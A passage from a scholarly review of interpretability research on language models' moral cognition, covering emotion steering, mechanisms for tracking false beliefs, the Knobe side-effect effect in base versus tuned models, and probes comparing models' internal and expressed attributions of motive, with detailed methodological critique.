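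The closest existing evidence comes from experiments on emotions. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues steered several models with emotion directions and had them judge short cases. In one, a salesman sells a used car with a defect he knows about, and the buyer later pays $1,000 for the repair. Steering towards anger tended to make the models assign more blame and recommend more punishment when they reasoned before answering. Without that reasoning, the effect was weaker in some models and absent or reversed in others. Steering towards disgust made the models condemn moral violations more, but they still condemned more harmful acts more strongly than less harmful ones.

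Both effects resemble findings on people, but results from another task suggest that the anger direction isn't very precise. Steering towards anger often increased how much public assistance the models thought someone in financial trouble should get, whereas angry people tend to give less. The researchers suggest that the direction may mix anger at a person with moral outrage or compassion. If so, an increase in blame might come from a general concern about injustice rather than from the appraisal that this particular person is responsible. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) leaves the same uncertainty. Its steering vector shifted the actions that models preferred, but the vector came from adding emotional context to moral cases, which can change many appraisals at once.

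Emotion words in the prompt affect verdicts too. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) added phrases such as "Feeling joy" to 4,678 first-person accounts of disputed behaviour, like buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one. Seven models rated how acceptable each act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Positive emotions raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.21 points on average, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1's ratings moved in the same directions, but by only 0.12 and 0.24.

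Remorse was an exception because it made acts more acceptable despite being unpleasant. Relief often made them less acceptable. Appraisals can explain this, but a simple good–bad scale can't. Someone who feels remorse accepts responsibility for a wrong, and someone who feels relief may have expected to get into trouble. The models would then be using the emotion as evidence about the person who acted, whereas in the human effect the experiment was meant to imitate, the judge's own feelings influence the verdict. When four people rated 100 of the same situations, their average rating was 3.82 without an added emotion, 4.02 with a positive one and 4.07 with a negative one. Only one of the four showed the models' typical pattern.

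## Testing for belief tracking

An observer who excuses Grace because she thought the poison was sugar has to track her belief separately from the facts. Psychologists test this ability with false-belief tasks, which they first used with children and which require no moral judgment. Interpretability researchers have since given similar tasks to language models and traced the steps from story to answer in more detail than anyone has for dual processes or appraisals.

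### Mistaken people and outdated photographs

*Left inferior-parietal lobe activity in perspective tasks* gives a typical example. Julia sees an ice cream van go to the lake but doesn't see it turn off to the town hall. Where will she look for it? The right answer is the lake, and anyone who ignores what Julia believes will say the town hall.

A correct answer also requires memory and the ability to disregard where the van is now, and neither is specific to reasoning about minds. Researchers therefore use the false-photograph task (Zaitchik, 1990) as a control. Julia photographs the van by the pond, the van moves to the market place, and the question is where the van is in the picture. In both tasks, a representation of the van stays the same after the van moves, but only Julia's belief is a mental state. The match isn't perfect, because the photograph correctly shows where the van used to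 be, whereas Julia is wrong about where it is now.

In *Taking common ground into account*, false beliefs produced more activity than false photographs in several brain regions, including the areas on both sides where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. If the tasks needed only memory and inference, they should have produced about equal activity. Results like this, which go back to a 2003 study by Saxe and Kanwisher, led many researchers to conclude that people have machinery specialised for thinking about minds. Other researchers are less sure. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* cites work linking the same temporo-parietal areas to non-mental perspectives too, and a study in which another of the regions responded as strongly to a person's appearance as to their thoughts.

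### Why a correct answer is not enough

Stories like Julia's are common in training text, so a model could answer correctly by using a shortcut or a memorised template, such as "if the character leaves, give the first location". Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, asked a 3-billion-parameter model what one character thinks another believes about an object's colour. The model was right about 94 per cent of the time when the text mentioned only one colour, because repeating that colour was enough. When the text mentioned both the believed and the true colour, it was right 28 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two.

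Wrong answers are also hard to interpret. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, cite a test in which GPT-4o, now an old model, scored 9 per cent on automatically generated stories selected to be difficult. But adults also sometimes fail on altered versions of the task. A model's answers therefore don't show whether it uses a mechanism specific to beliefs, a template, or a general way of keeping track of things.

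### Bob, Carla and two drinks

In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote simple stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. The containers are opaque, so if Carla can't see Bob fill the jar, the right answer for what she believes it holds is "unknown". The researchers studied three instruction-tuned models, mainly Llama-3-70B, and ran each experiment on 80 examples that the model answered correctly.

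They wrote down an algorithm that could solve the task, then swapped hidden states between stories to see whether the model's answers changed as the algorithm predicted. The algorithm uses ordering IDs, which record whether a character, object or drink comes first or second in the story. If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, the steps in Llama-3-70B are:

1. In layers 20 to 34, the hidden states at "Carla" and "cup" contain the ordering IDs "second character" and "second object".
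2. In layers 33 to 38, the hidden state at "coffee" contains copies of both IDs, along with its own, "second drink". These copies bind Carla, the cup and the coffee together.
3. The question mentions Carla and the cup again, and by layer 34 copies of their IDs have reached the last word piece of the prompt. Attention heads find the drink with matching IDs and bring back its ordering ID, "second drink".
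4. That ID stays at the last position until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, attention heads use it to find the second drink and bring back the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of the two retrievals a lookback. The model puts one copy of an ID beside information it may use later and another where it will use that information, and an attention head matches the two copies. This suits a model that processes the story before the question, because it can label every drink and later retrieve whichever one the question is about.

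The best evidence comes from copying the hidden state at the last position from a second story into the original one. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob comes second with another new drink, so the right answer about Carla's cup is "tea", the first drink. When the researchers copied the state after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the hidden state contained the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. Since "beer" is the wrong answer in the original story and doesn't appear in the second, this result makes sense only if the copied state meant "first drink".

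If the story adds that Carla can observe Bob, the model should answer "beer" instead of "unknown" when asked what Carla believes is in the jar. Prakash and colleagues found another lookback that handles this case. They took hidden states from a story where one character can see the other and copied them into a story where she can't. Copying the states at the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and copying the states at the question and answer changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when they copied both sets of states, as one would expect if an attention head has to match them. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers couldn't determine exactly what this lookback retrieves.

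Characters in these stories may not know what a container holds, but they are never mistaken about it, because each character fills one container and nobody changes the contents afterwards. Prakash and colleagues also report that the mechanism generalises to BigToM, another set of stories about beliefs. Most of the mechanism's steps would be equally useful for answering "What did Carla put in the cup?", which isn't about belief. Researchers need a comparison like the false-photograph task to find out whether any part of the mechanism is specific to beliefs.

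### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues made this comparison. In one of their belief stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob drives it to Juniper Lane either after she leaves or while she watches. In the photograph version, someone photographs the truck before or after the move. A third task uses Python code instead of a story. The command `b = a.copy()` makes a separate list that keeps its old values when `a` changes, while `b = a` only gives the same list a second name, so `b` changes too. Asking for a value in `b` after changing `a` is like asking where Alice would look for the truck.

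The main model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the researchers repeated some of the tests in Gemma-2-27B. They patched one attention head at a time, at the last word piece of the prompt, and measured

score = [*L*(predicted) − *L*(original)] with patching − [*L*(predicted) − *L*(original)] without patching

where *L* is an answer's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. "Original" is the correct answer to the prompt that receives the patch, and "predicted" is the answer the model should move towards if the head carries the information in question.

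To find heads that signal a mismatch between a representation and the world, they paired prompts with the same correct answer, Elm Avenue. In one, Alice misses the truck's move from Elm Avenue to Juniper Lane, so she would go to its old location. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue, so she would go to its new one. Copying a head from the first prompt into the second should change nothing if the head carries only the answer, but should push the model towards Juniper Lane if it signals that Alice's information is out of date. The score is the resulting increase in Juniper Lane's logit relative to Elm Avenue's. If the logits for Elm Avenue and Juniper Lane are 14 and 11 without patching, and 13 and 12 with it, the score is (12 − 13) − (11 − 14) = 2.

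In the belief task, the high-scoring heads were mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48. The researchers then used pairs in which the answer changed but Alice's information was out of date in both or in neither. The high-scoring heads were now mostly in layers 36 to 46, and only five were in both groups. When the mismatch and the answer both changed, each head's score was close to the sum of its two separate scores, with a correlation of 0.98 across all 1,920 heads. So the middle layers seem to signal whether the representation is out of date, and later heads seem to retrieve the answer.

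The same heads mattered in all three tasks. For the mismatch signal, the heads' scores correlated at 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs. Shared wording can't explain this pattern, because the belief stories share much more vocabulary with the photograph stories than with Python. However, most heads have scores near zero, so a few strong heads can produce a high correlation, and a weaker head that responds only to beliefs could go unnoticed.

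Steering gave a more varied picture. For 22 of the mismatch heads, Sahin and colleagues computed the average difference in output between prompts with outdated and up-to-date representations. They did this separately for each task, then added the resulting directions to the heads' outputs in every task. The table gives the shift towards the other answer, beyond that of a random direction, as a percentage of the shift from the task's own direction:

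| Task | Direction from beliefs | Direction from photographs | Direction from code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 100 | 111 | 75 |
| Photographs | 68 | 100 | 23 |
| Code | 36 | 39 | 100 |

The direction from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than the direction from beliefs did. The other effects were smaller, especially between code and photographs. The heads therefore seem to carry a signal that all three tasks share, plus something that differs between tasks.

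The signal partly controls where the retrieval heads attend. When Alice had missed the move, these heads gave 11.5 per cent of their attention to the old location and 3.5 per cent to the current one. Subtracting a mismatch direction from the hidden state just before the layers containing these heads made them attend more to the current location than to the old one, but only 5 per cent of the model's answers switched to the current location. Adding the direction when Alice had seen the move switched 31 per cent of answers to the old location. The retrieval heads' attention is apparently one of several routes by which the signal affects the answer.

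### What "domain-general" means here

Sahin and colleagues call the mechanism domain-general because the same heads do similar work for a belief, a photograph and a list. But they expect the heads to matter in other mindreading tasks only when the model has to track a divergence between two states of affairs.

Even "mismatch" may not quite describe the signal. In some programs, the researchers changed one element of a list and asked about another, which was the same in the copy and the original. The heads still distinguished copies from aliases. This would be like signalling that Alice's information is out of date when the question is about the truck's colour, which hasn't changed.

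The finding also does not rule out components specific to beliefs, as Sahin and colleagues say. They patched only at the last word piece. By then the model has already used a clue, such as "unable to see the truck", to infer that Alice missed the move. In the photograph task the clue is when someone took the picture, and in Python it is the word "copy". A model could use dedicated components to infer what Alice knows from what she saw, then pass the result to heads that are also used in the other tasks.

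Some evidence suggests that this inference is a separate step. In Steele and colleagues' stories, two people paint the same cup different colours and a third sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter the observer saw changed the model's answer about the observer's belief in 99 per cent of cases. When the text stated what someone believed, adding a sentence about what they saw made almost no difference. None of these studies compares the step from seeing to believing with the equivalent step for photographs.

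### Evidence for specialised parts

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) report results closer to the view from brain research. They estimated how much each feed-forward neuron in six models contributed to each of 46 tasks, and selected the top 0.1 per cent for each task. The overlap between these sets averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks of the same kind and 3.0 per cent for tasks of different kinds. Disabling the neurons for one social task, such as attributing a belief or judging a norm, reduced accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on other social tasks, but by only 2.0 points on tasks about language, formal reasoning or the physical world.

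This doesn't necessarily contradict Sahin and colleagues, who studied attention heads. General-purpose heads could move information that more specialised neurons then process. The comparison tasks also differ. They cover topics like arithmetic, grammar and whether objects float, and none matches a false-belief story as closely as a false photograph does. Neurons that respond to people and their relationships could therefore produce the same result as neurons that track beliefs. *Mechanist* (2026) reports "belief heads" in the Pythia and OLMo models, found by ranking heads by their importance for belief tasks. Sahin and colleagues' mismatch heads would probably rank highly on such a test too, so the same control is needed to justify the name "belief heads".

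Other researchers have used false-photograph stories as neuroscientists do, to look for units that respond more to beliefs than to photographs. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used ten stories of each kind to select such units in 11 language models. Disabling these units reduced performance on belief questions no more than disabling random units did, and disabling units selected with arithmetic problems reduced it more. Sahin and colleagues' results suggest one reason. If a model uses the same heads for beliefs and photographs, subtracting one response from the other removes the mechanism the researchers are looking for.

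Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had more success with 100 new stories per condition and a wider range of contrasts. Disabling the units they selected reduced performance on mindreading tasks more than disabling the least responsive units did. But in the models they checked, disabling the selected units had a similar effect on entity tracking, the task of following which object is where. This again suggests that much of what models use to answer questions about beliefs is not specific to beliefs.

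### One mechanism or two

Sahin and colleagues suggest that their mismatch signal and the lookback are parts of one process. The signal would determine whether the model uses the old value or the current one, and a lookback would then retrieve the word. The two accounts are fairly compatible, since both describe information that reaches the end of the prompt before the answer does and indicates which item to retrieve. Both teams also found evidence for their account in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but nobody has shown that the same heads are involved in both the signal and the lookback.

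Alternatively, the mismatch signal may itself be an ordering ID. In all three of Sahin and colleagues' tasks, the outdated value comes before the current one in the text. A head that signals the model to use the first value would therefore behave much like one that signals that a value is out of date. The researchers added filler text to the Python prompts to control for the answer's exact position, but this leaves the old and new values in the same order. A story that reverses the order could separate the two explanations: "The truck is on Juniper Lane. Bob drove it there from Elm Avenue after Alice had seen it and left."

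Steele and colleagues did randomise the order of the two statements in prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They found that one part of the hidden state holds a colour, whether believed or true, and that separate parts at the end of the question select which of the two colours the model outputs. Order alone can't explain that selection. They describe the lookback as one way for a colour to reach the shared part when the model has to infer the belief, and say that a belief stated in the text gets there directly. They also think the selecting parts may be similar to the pointer in a lookback, but say this needs a further test.

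The selection doesn't seem to be specific to beliefs either. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) found the part of the hidden state that selects the value in one context, such as a hypothetical situation. The same part worked to a large extent for beliefs, paintings and the past. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random part and 1 is full control, transfer between contexts averaged 0.71 to 0.89 in three small models.

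### From beliefs to verdicts

The human research has been more useful for its experiments than for its main conclusion. Psychologists introduced the false-photograph task to rule out that people solve false-belief tasks with general abilities. In language models, it helped to show that the models rely substantially on general machinery. Without it, Sahin and colleagues could easily have called the attention heads they found "belief heads". The claim that belief tracking uses specialised machinery has not held up for the part of the mechanism they found, much as the heads behind moral verdicts turned out to serve other norms too. We can infer little from this about whether the claim is true of people, whose brains may solve the problem differently.

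Neither the lookback study nor Sahin and colleagues' study asked a model for a moral verdict. A model that can report Grace's belief might not use it when judging her, even though that belief would excuse the harm. Steele and colleagues offer a reason to take this possibility seriously in their companion paper. They gave a small Qwen model a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. Changing one part of the hidden state always changed the colour the model reported but never changed who received the object, which a different part controlled. In a second model, the separation was only partial. A researcher who finds where a model holds the belief it reports may therefore have to look elsewhere for the belief that affects its verdict.

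Grace's case also contains two false representations, her belief and the label on the container. A head that signals any mismatch with the world could respond to the label whether or not Grace has read it. To excuse her, a model has to connect the mismatch to Grace. Sahin and colleagues' stories can't show whether the heads they studied connect a mismatch to a particular character, because each story has only one character whose belief could be out of date.

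## Testing how models attribute intention and motive

An observer who knows that Grace thought the poison was sugar still has to judge what she intended to do. Mindreading accounts treat that judgment as an input to the moral judgment. But people's judgments of intention depend partly on whether the outcome was good or bad. A language model can also agree with people about someone's character while attributing different motives to that person than people do.

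### The chairman's side effect

The best-known evidence that outcomes affect judgments of intention is the experiment with the company chairman who cares only about profit. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally in one version of the story, but not that he helped it intentionally in the other. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, found the same pattern with a second story, in which a lieutenant who wants to capture a hill, and doesn't care about the soldiers, moves them either into or out of the enemy's line of fire. In this experiment, 77 per cent of participants called the harm intentional, but only 30 per cent called the help intentional. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the two experiments gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. The asymmetry in judgments of intention is now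 called the Knobe effect, and researchers have since found it in other cultures, in children and with many other stories.

The cause of the side-effect effect is still in dispute. One proposal is that people want to blame the chairman and call the harm intentional to justify doing so. Anger doesn't seem to be the source of this wish. In *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017) found that people who get angry easily rated the harm as slightly less intentional than others did, though the researchers think a motive to blame could operate without emotion. Cova, in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, describes a case that is harder for this proposal to explain. When the chairman's programme lowers sales in New Jersey, most people say that the chairman lowered them intentionally, but when it raises sales, most say that the chairman did not raise them intentionally. Yet they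 do not blame the chairman in the first case more than they praise the chairman in the second.

Others suggest that people say "intentionally" to convey criticism, without believing that the chairman meant to do harm. When Guglielmo and Malle let participants choose the most accurate of four descriptions, 86 per cent chose "knowingly" and 1 per cent "intentionally". Cova replies that this method may be unreliable, because people also rarely choose "intentionally" when the chairman harms the environment as a means to an end, which most philosophers would call intentional.

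People may also read different attitudes into the same indifference. We expect others to prevent bad outcomes, so not caring about harm suggests that the chairman would accept it, while not caring about a benefit doesn't suggest that he favors it. Guglielmo reports that when researchers made the harmful chairman less welcoming of the outcome and the helpful one more so, people judged the two side effects equally intentional. Quillien and German offer a related account in *A simple definition of ‘intentionally’*, where an outcome is intentional to the extent that it depended on how much the agent wanted it.

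The effect may have more than one cause. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* (Ngo, Kelly and colleagues, 2015) found that stronger emotional reactions went with higher ratings of intention only for harmful side effects. For helpful side effects, ratings were lower when participants thought the behaviour was rare. In another experiment, the chairman's plan turned a product yellow. Participants had almost no emotional reaction to this but still rated it as more intentional than helping the environment.

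Of the possible causes of the side-effect effect, word usage is the easiest for a language model to copy. *The Side-Effect Effect and “Intentionally”* (2026) examines how Americans use "intentionally" in a large collection of texts, where the word occurs 7,511 times. It mostly accompanies violence, deception and theft, and fewer than 10 per cent of its uses are positive. "Intentionally harmed" may therefore sound more natural than "intentionally helped". A model trained on such text could reproduce the human answers without having a motive to blame anyone or inferring any attitude. Its training data probably also includes philosophers' discussions of the chairman case.

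Researchers could tell several of these explanations apart in a model by changing the test:

| Explanation | Change that should shrink the difference between harm and help |
|---|---|
| Motive to blame | Replace the environment with sales in New Jersey |
| Implied criticism | Offer "knowingly" as an alternative answer |
| Attitude inferred from indifference | Make the harmful chairman reluctant and the helpful one keen |
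| Word association | Ask the question without the word "intentionally" |

### The Knobe effect before and after tuning

Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025), in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for the effect in base and instruction-tuned models. They used 80 scenarios by Ngo and colleagues, half with harmful and half with helpful side effects. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths. The researchers sampled 283 answers to each scenario and computed

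gap = mean rating for harmful side effects − mean rating for helpful side effects

The human figures come from an earlier study in which 22 people rated 20 of the scenarios:

| | Gap, base model | Gap, tuned model | Harmful, tuned | Helpful, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.05 | 1.70 | 6.97 | 5.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 8.15 | 6.55 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 8.06 | 6.39 |
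| Gemma-2-2B | −0.09 | 3.08 | 7.76 | 4.68 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 9.92 | 6.09 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.39 | 6.07 | 9.83 | 3.76 |
| People | | 3.15 | 7.62 | 4.47 |

All six tuned models show a gap in the human direction, but their ratings resemble people's less than the gaps suggest. Four of them rate even the helpful side effects above the midpoint of 5, while people mostly deny that such effects are intentional.

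Raimondi and colleagues conclude that tuning is the main cause of the effect. They suggest that tuning amplifies an asymmetry already latent in the base model because, unlike training on text alone, it rewards consistent judgments. If so, word association can't fully explain the effect, since the base models learned from the same kind of text and barely showed it.

Another possibility is that the base models did not use the rating scale properly. Most of their average ratings were between 3.5 and 5.6, whatever the side effect. Wu and Shi (2026) had this problem with the base version of Gemma 4 12B in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, even after giving it four example ratings. On a six-point scale, it rated texts that stated a motive only about half a point higher than texts that stated the opposite motive. The tuned version's ratings differed by 2.3 to 2.7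 points. A base model whose ratings hardly distinguish stated motives can't show much of a Knobe effect, whatever it has learned about intention.

The researchers could add a simple control by asking whether Bill intentionally released the gadget, both in the original story and in a version where he releases it by pressing the wrong button. A gap of 0.06 between harmful and helpful side effects would be informative if a base model rated these 9 and 2, but would mean very little if it rated them 5.0 and 4.5.

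### What the layer patch replaces

Raimondi and colleagues then tried to locate the effect within the models. At the last position of the prompt, the average hidden states for harmful and helpful scenarios differed little in the base models but more in the tuned models, mainly in the middle and later layers. This comparison doesn't isolate judgments of intention, because a story about killing babies differs in many ways from one about helping them. Ngo and colleagues had also varied the wording within each pair so that participants couldn't guess what was coming.

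The causal test was a patch between the two versions of a model. For each layer *l*, the researchers ran the base model on a scenario up to that layer and let the tuned model finish:

patched answer = tuned layers after *l*, applied to the base model's hidden state after layer *l*

At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral-7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. Raimondi and colleagues take this as evidence that a few middle to late layers contain the bias.

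The result is weaker evidence of location than it seems, because the hidden state after layer *l* contains the combined output of all the layers up to *l*. If the patch came before the first of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers, nearly the whole tuned model would still run, and the gap would stay near 1.60. If it came after the last layer, nearly the whole base model would have run, and the gap would be close to the base model's 0.24. The gap must therefore drop somewhere between these two points, even if tuning had spread the bias evenly over all 32 layers.

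The layer where the gap falls may even be evidence against locating the bias in the later layers. To test general abilities, Raimondi and colleagues patched Llama at layer 11, a layer where the gap was low. Layers 12 to 32 were still tuned, yet they could not produce the effect from the base model's state. Something that tuning changed in the first 11 layers therefore seems necessary, either for the bias or for answering the question at all.

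Losing that ability would also remove the gap, since a model that answers 7 to every question has a gap of zero. The paper gives only the lowest gap for each model, without the average ratings behind it. All three are lower than the base models' gaps of 0.24, 0.06 and 0.51, although undoing the effect of tuning should only return them to those levels. This may be partly because the researchers chose the lowest of several dozen values. Still, two of the gaps are 0.00, which is what one would expect if the patched models gave nearly the same rating whatever the side effect.

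The patched models did well on four standard multiple-choice tests, which Raimondi and colleagues take to show that the patch is precise. Their average score barely changed, but the separate scores tell a different story:

| Mistral-7B | General knowledge (MMLU) | Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | 42.6% |
| Tuned | 53.4% | 55.9% |
| Tuned, with patch | 59.3% | 46.1% |

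On both tests, the patch moved the tuned model's results most of the way back to the base model's. General knowledge scores in Llama and Gemma also ended up closer to those of their base models. The patch seems to undo much of what tuning did, and the Knobe effect may be one of many things it removes.

The control with the wrong button would show whether the patched model can still judge intention. The model should still rate the deliberate release high and the accidental one low, even as the gap between harmful and helpful side effects disappears. Testing the claim about location requires a narrower patch. The researchers could keep the tuned model's hidden state and replace only what one layer adds to it with what the same layer adds in the base model. They could also copy tuned states into the base model to see at which layer the effect appears.

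Neither experiment would show whether condemning the harm leads the model to call it intentional. In people, Ngo and colleagues found that emotional reactions predicted blame, which in turn predicted judgments of intention. This order fitted the ratings better than the reverse. A comparable test on a model would remove a direction for blame and check whether the gap shrinks.

### Same verdict, different motives

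A model may match people's ratings of someone's character but attribute different motives to that person. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) tested this with a story that other researchers had given to two human samples, of 125 and 742 people. In the story, a physician named Dr Bauer finds out about a colleague's insurance fraud, which consists of charging for work that nobody did. Depending on the version, Dr Bauer says nothing or tells the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a newspaper. Participants rated Dr Bauer's character and four possible motives: duty, concern for others, self-interest and intent to harm.

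Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broadly reproduced the human ranking of Dr Bauer's character across the four versions. In the smaller human sample, ratings of his concern for others were essentially the same whether he reported the fraud or kept quiet (a difference of −0.01 on a six-point scale). In the models, these ratings were 0.65 to 3.52 points higher when he reported it. Reporting also raised people's ratings of his intent to harm by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings changed by between −0.38 and 0.49. People apparently admired the whistleblower but suspected some hostility, and the models expressed much less of that suspicion.

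The ratings alone can't explain the missing suspicion. The model may not represent Dr Bauer as hostile, or it may do so but leave this out of its answers, for example because its developers trained it not to speak ill of people who report fraud. The ratings can't explain the surplus of concern either, since the model might represent all the concern it reports or add some when it answers.

### Two readings on one scale

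Wu and Shi designed their study to separate these possibilities in the tuned version of Gemma 4 12B. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did, self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower, and intent to harm 0.47 to 0.97 points lower. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5, differed from people in the same directions on all three motives, but outsiders can't examine their hidden states.

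To train their probes, Wu and Shi described 70 everyday events unlike the story about the fraud, each in four versions with different motives. In one event, Tom tells the landlord that a neighbour keeps a dog. Depending on the version, he does it because rules should be respected, because the dog is alone all day, because he wants the neighbour's larger flat, or because the two had argued. The action is the same each time, so it doesn't reveal the motive to a probe. Some other texts denied the malicious motive ("He did not want to get the tenant into trouble"), which prevents a probe from succeeding by detecting the word "trouble". Three volunteers who sorted the texts by motive agreed with the labels 98 per cent of the time.

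The model then read the story about Dr Bauer and a statement such as "Dr Bauer wanted to harm others". At the position where it was about to write its rating, the researchers took the probe's score, which is the internal reading, and the average rating implied by the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 6, which is the expressed reading. They put both on a common scale:

index = (reading − *r*₀) / (*r*₁ − *r*₀)

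Here *r*₁ is the average reading for the texts that state the motive, and *r*₀ is the average for the texts that state its opposite. Intent to harm is the opposite of duty, and self-interest is the opposite of concern for others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's ratings for intent to harm average 4.0 on texts that state this intent and 1.5 on texts that state duty as the motive. A rating of 2.0 for Dr Bauer then has an index of (2.0 − 1.5) / 2.5 = 0.2. If the probe's scores on the same texts average 5 and −5, a score of −3 for Dr Bauer also has an index of (−3 + 5) / 10 = 0.2, so the rating and the probe score indicate the same degree of malice. If the probe score were 3 instead, the internal index would be 0.8, and the low rating would look like suppression.

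### Weak malice and surplus virtue

Wu and Shi registered their analysis twice before running it. The first registration predicted that the internal reading of intent to harm would exceed the expressed one, as it would if the model were suppressing it. The data did not support that prediction. The second registration covered all four motives and named two versions of the story as decisive, those in which Dr Bauer reports the fraud to the compliance department or to the authorities:

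| Motive | Reported to | Internal | Expressed | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Compliance | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.05 (−0.21 to 0.13) |
| Self-interest | Authorities | −0.15 | −0.17 | −0.03 (−0.20 to 0.15) |
| Intent to harm | Compliance | 0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 (−0.12 to 0.06) |
| Intent to harm | Authorities | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.15 (−0.15 to 0.06) |
| Duty | Compliance | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.49 (0.28 to 0.70) |
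| Duty | Authorities | 0.66 | 1.26 | 0.61 (0.40 to 0.84) |
| Concern for others | Compliance | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.97) |
| Concern for others | Authorities | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.67 (0.49 to 0.87) |

The internal and expressed readings of self-interest and intent to harm are all close to zero. Wu and Shi conclude that the model represents little malice in Dr Bauer and that its answers reflect this. For duty and concern, the expressed readings are much higher than the internal ones, so they conclude that the model's answers attribute more virtue to Dr Bauer than it represents internally.

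A low internal reading is informative only if the probe would detect malice when it is present. Wu and Shi checked this by adding different sentences to the story. When the added sentence stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm the colleague, the internal reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01. When it gave Dr Bauer a reason to resent the colleague, the internal reading rose by 0.24 and the expressed one by 0.20. Adding that the events happened on a Tuesday afternoon made little difference.

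The model's own words fit this conclusion. In a parallel story about an insurance employee, between 8 and 16 per cent of human answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, depending on the version, compared with at most 1 per cent of the model's answers. Adding a sentence that gave the employee a grudge raised the model's figure to between 55 and 93 per cent. When the added sentence was instead about moving an armchair, and of similar length, the figure was 7 per cent or less.

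The evidence against suppression of intent to harm is less secure than it looks in the table. Both estimates are negative, as they would be under suppression, and both lie at the edge of their intervals. Wu and Shi obtained the intervals by repeating the analysis on random resamples of the 70 events, and most repetitions gave values closer to zero than the original estimates. Another standard method, which uses the same resamples but reflects the interval around the estimate, would give roughly −0.30 to −0.12 for the first estimate and −0.36 to −0.15 for the second. Neither interval includes zero. A suppression of 0.12 to 0.15 would equal about 0.3 to 0.4 points on the rating scale, a noticeable part of the model's shortfall from human ratings.

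The evidence for the surplus of virtue has a different weakness. The researchers trained the probes on stated motives, so the probes may respond less to motives that a reader has to infer. When an added sentence put Dr Bauer in competition with the colleague for a job, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50, but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. It is more likely that the probe missed an inference the model had made than that the model exaggerated self-interest at the last moment. The probe for concern for others could be missing inferences in the same way.

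The evidence for duty is stronger because part of it doesn't depend on the probe. The model's duty ratings for Dr Bauer had an index above 1, meaning they were higher than its ratings for texts that state duty outright. But reporting insurance fraud may deserve a higher rating for "wanted to follow a moral obligation" than telling a landlord about a dog.

It also matters where the probe reads the hidden state. In the training texts, the model is about to give a high rating exactly when the text states the motive, so a probe could learn to detect the coming digit instead of the motive. Internal and expressed readings would then agree automatically, even if the model were suppressing something. The large differences for duty and concern show that the probes don't detect only the digit. Reading the hidden state at the end of the story, before the statement the model rates, would be a cleaner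 test.

### Moving the motives

Finally, Wu and Shi steered the model's hidden state at the answer position. For each motive, they used the difference between the mean hidden states for texts that state the motive and texts that state its opposite. Adding 88 per cent of this difference for intent to harm, or 92 per cent for self-interest, brought the rating for that motive to the human level. Subtracting up to 80 per cent of the difference for duty hardly changed the duty rating. Beyond that the rating fell steeply, and at 100 per cent it was 0.80 points below the human average.

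Wu and Shi see this threshold as a further sign that the two halves of the bias differ. But a rating near the top of the scale could also show a threshold if the model is almost certain to answer 6. A moderate push would then leave 6 as the most probable digit, and the average would barely move until another digit became more probable than 6.

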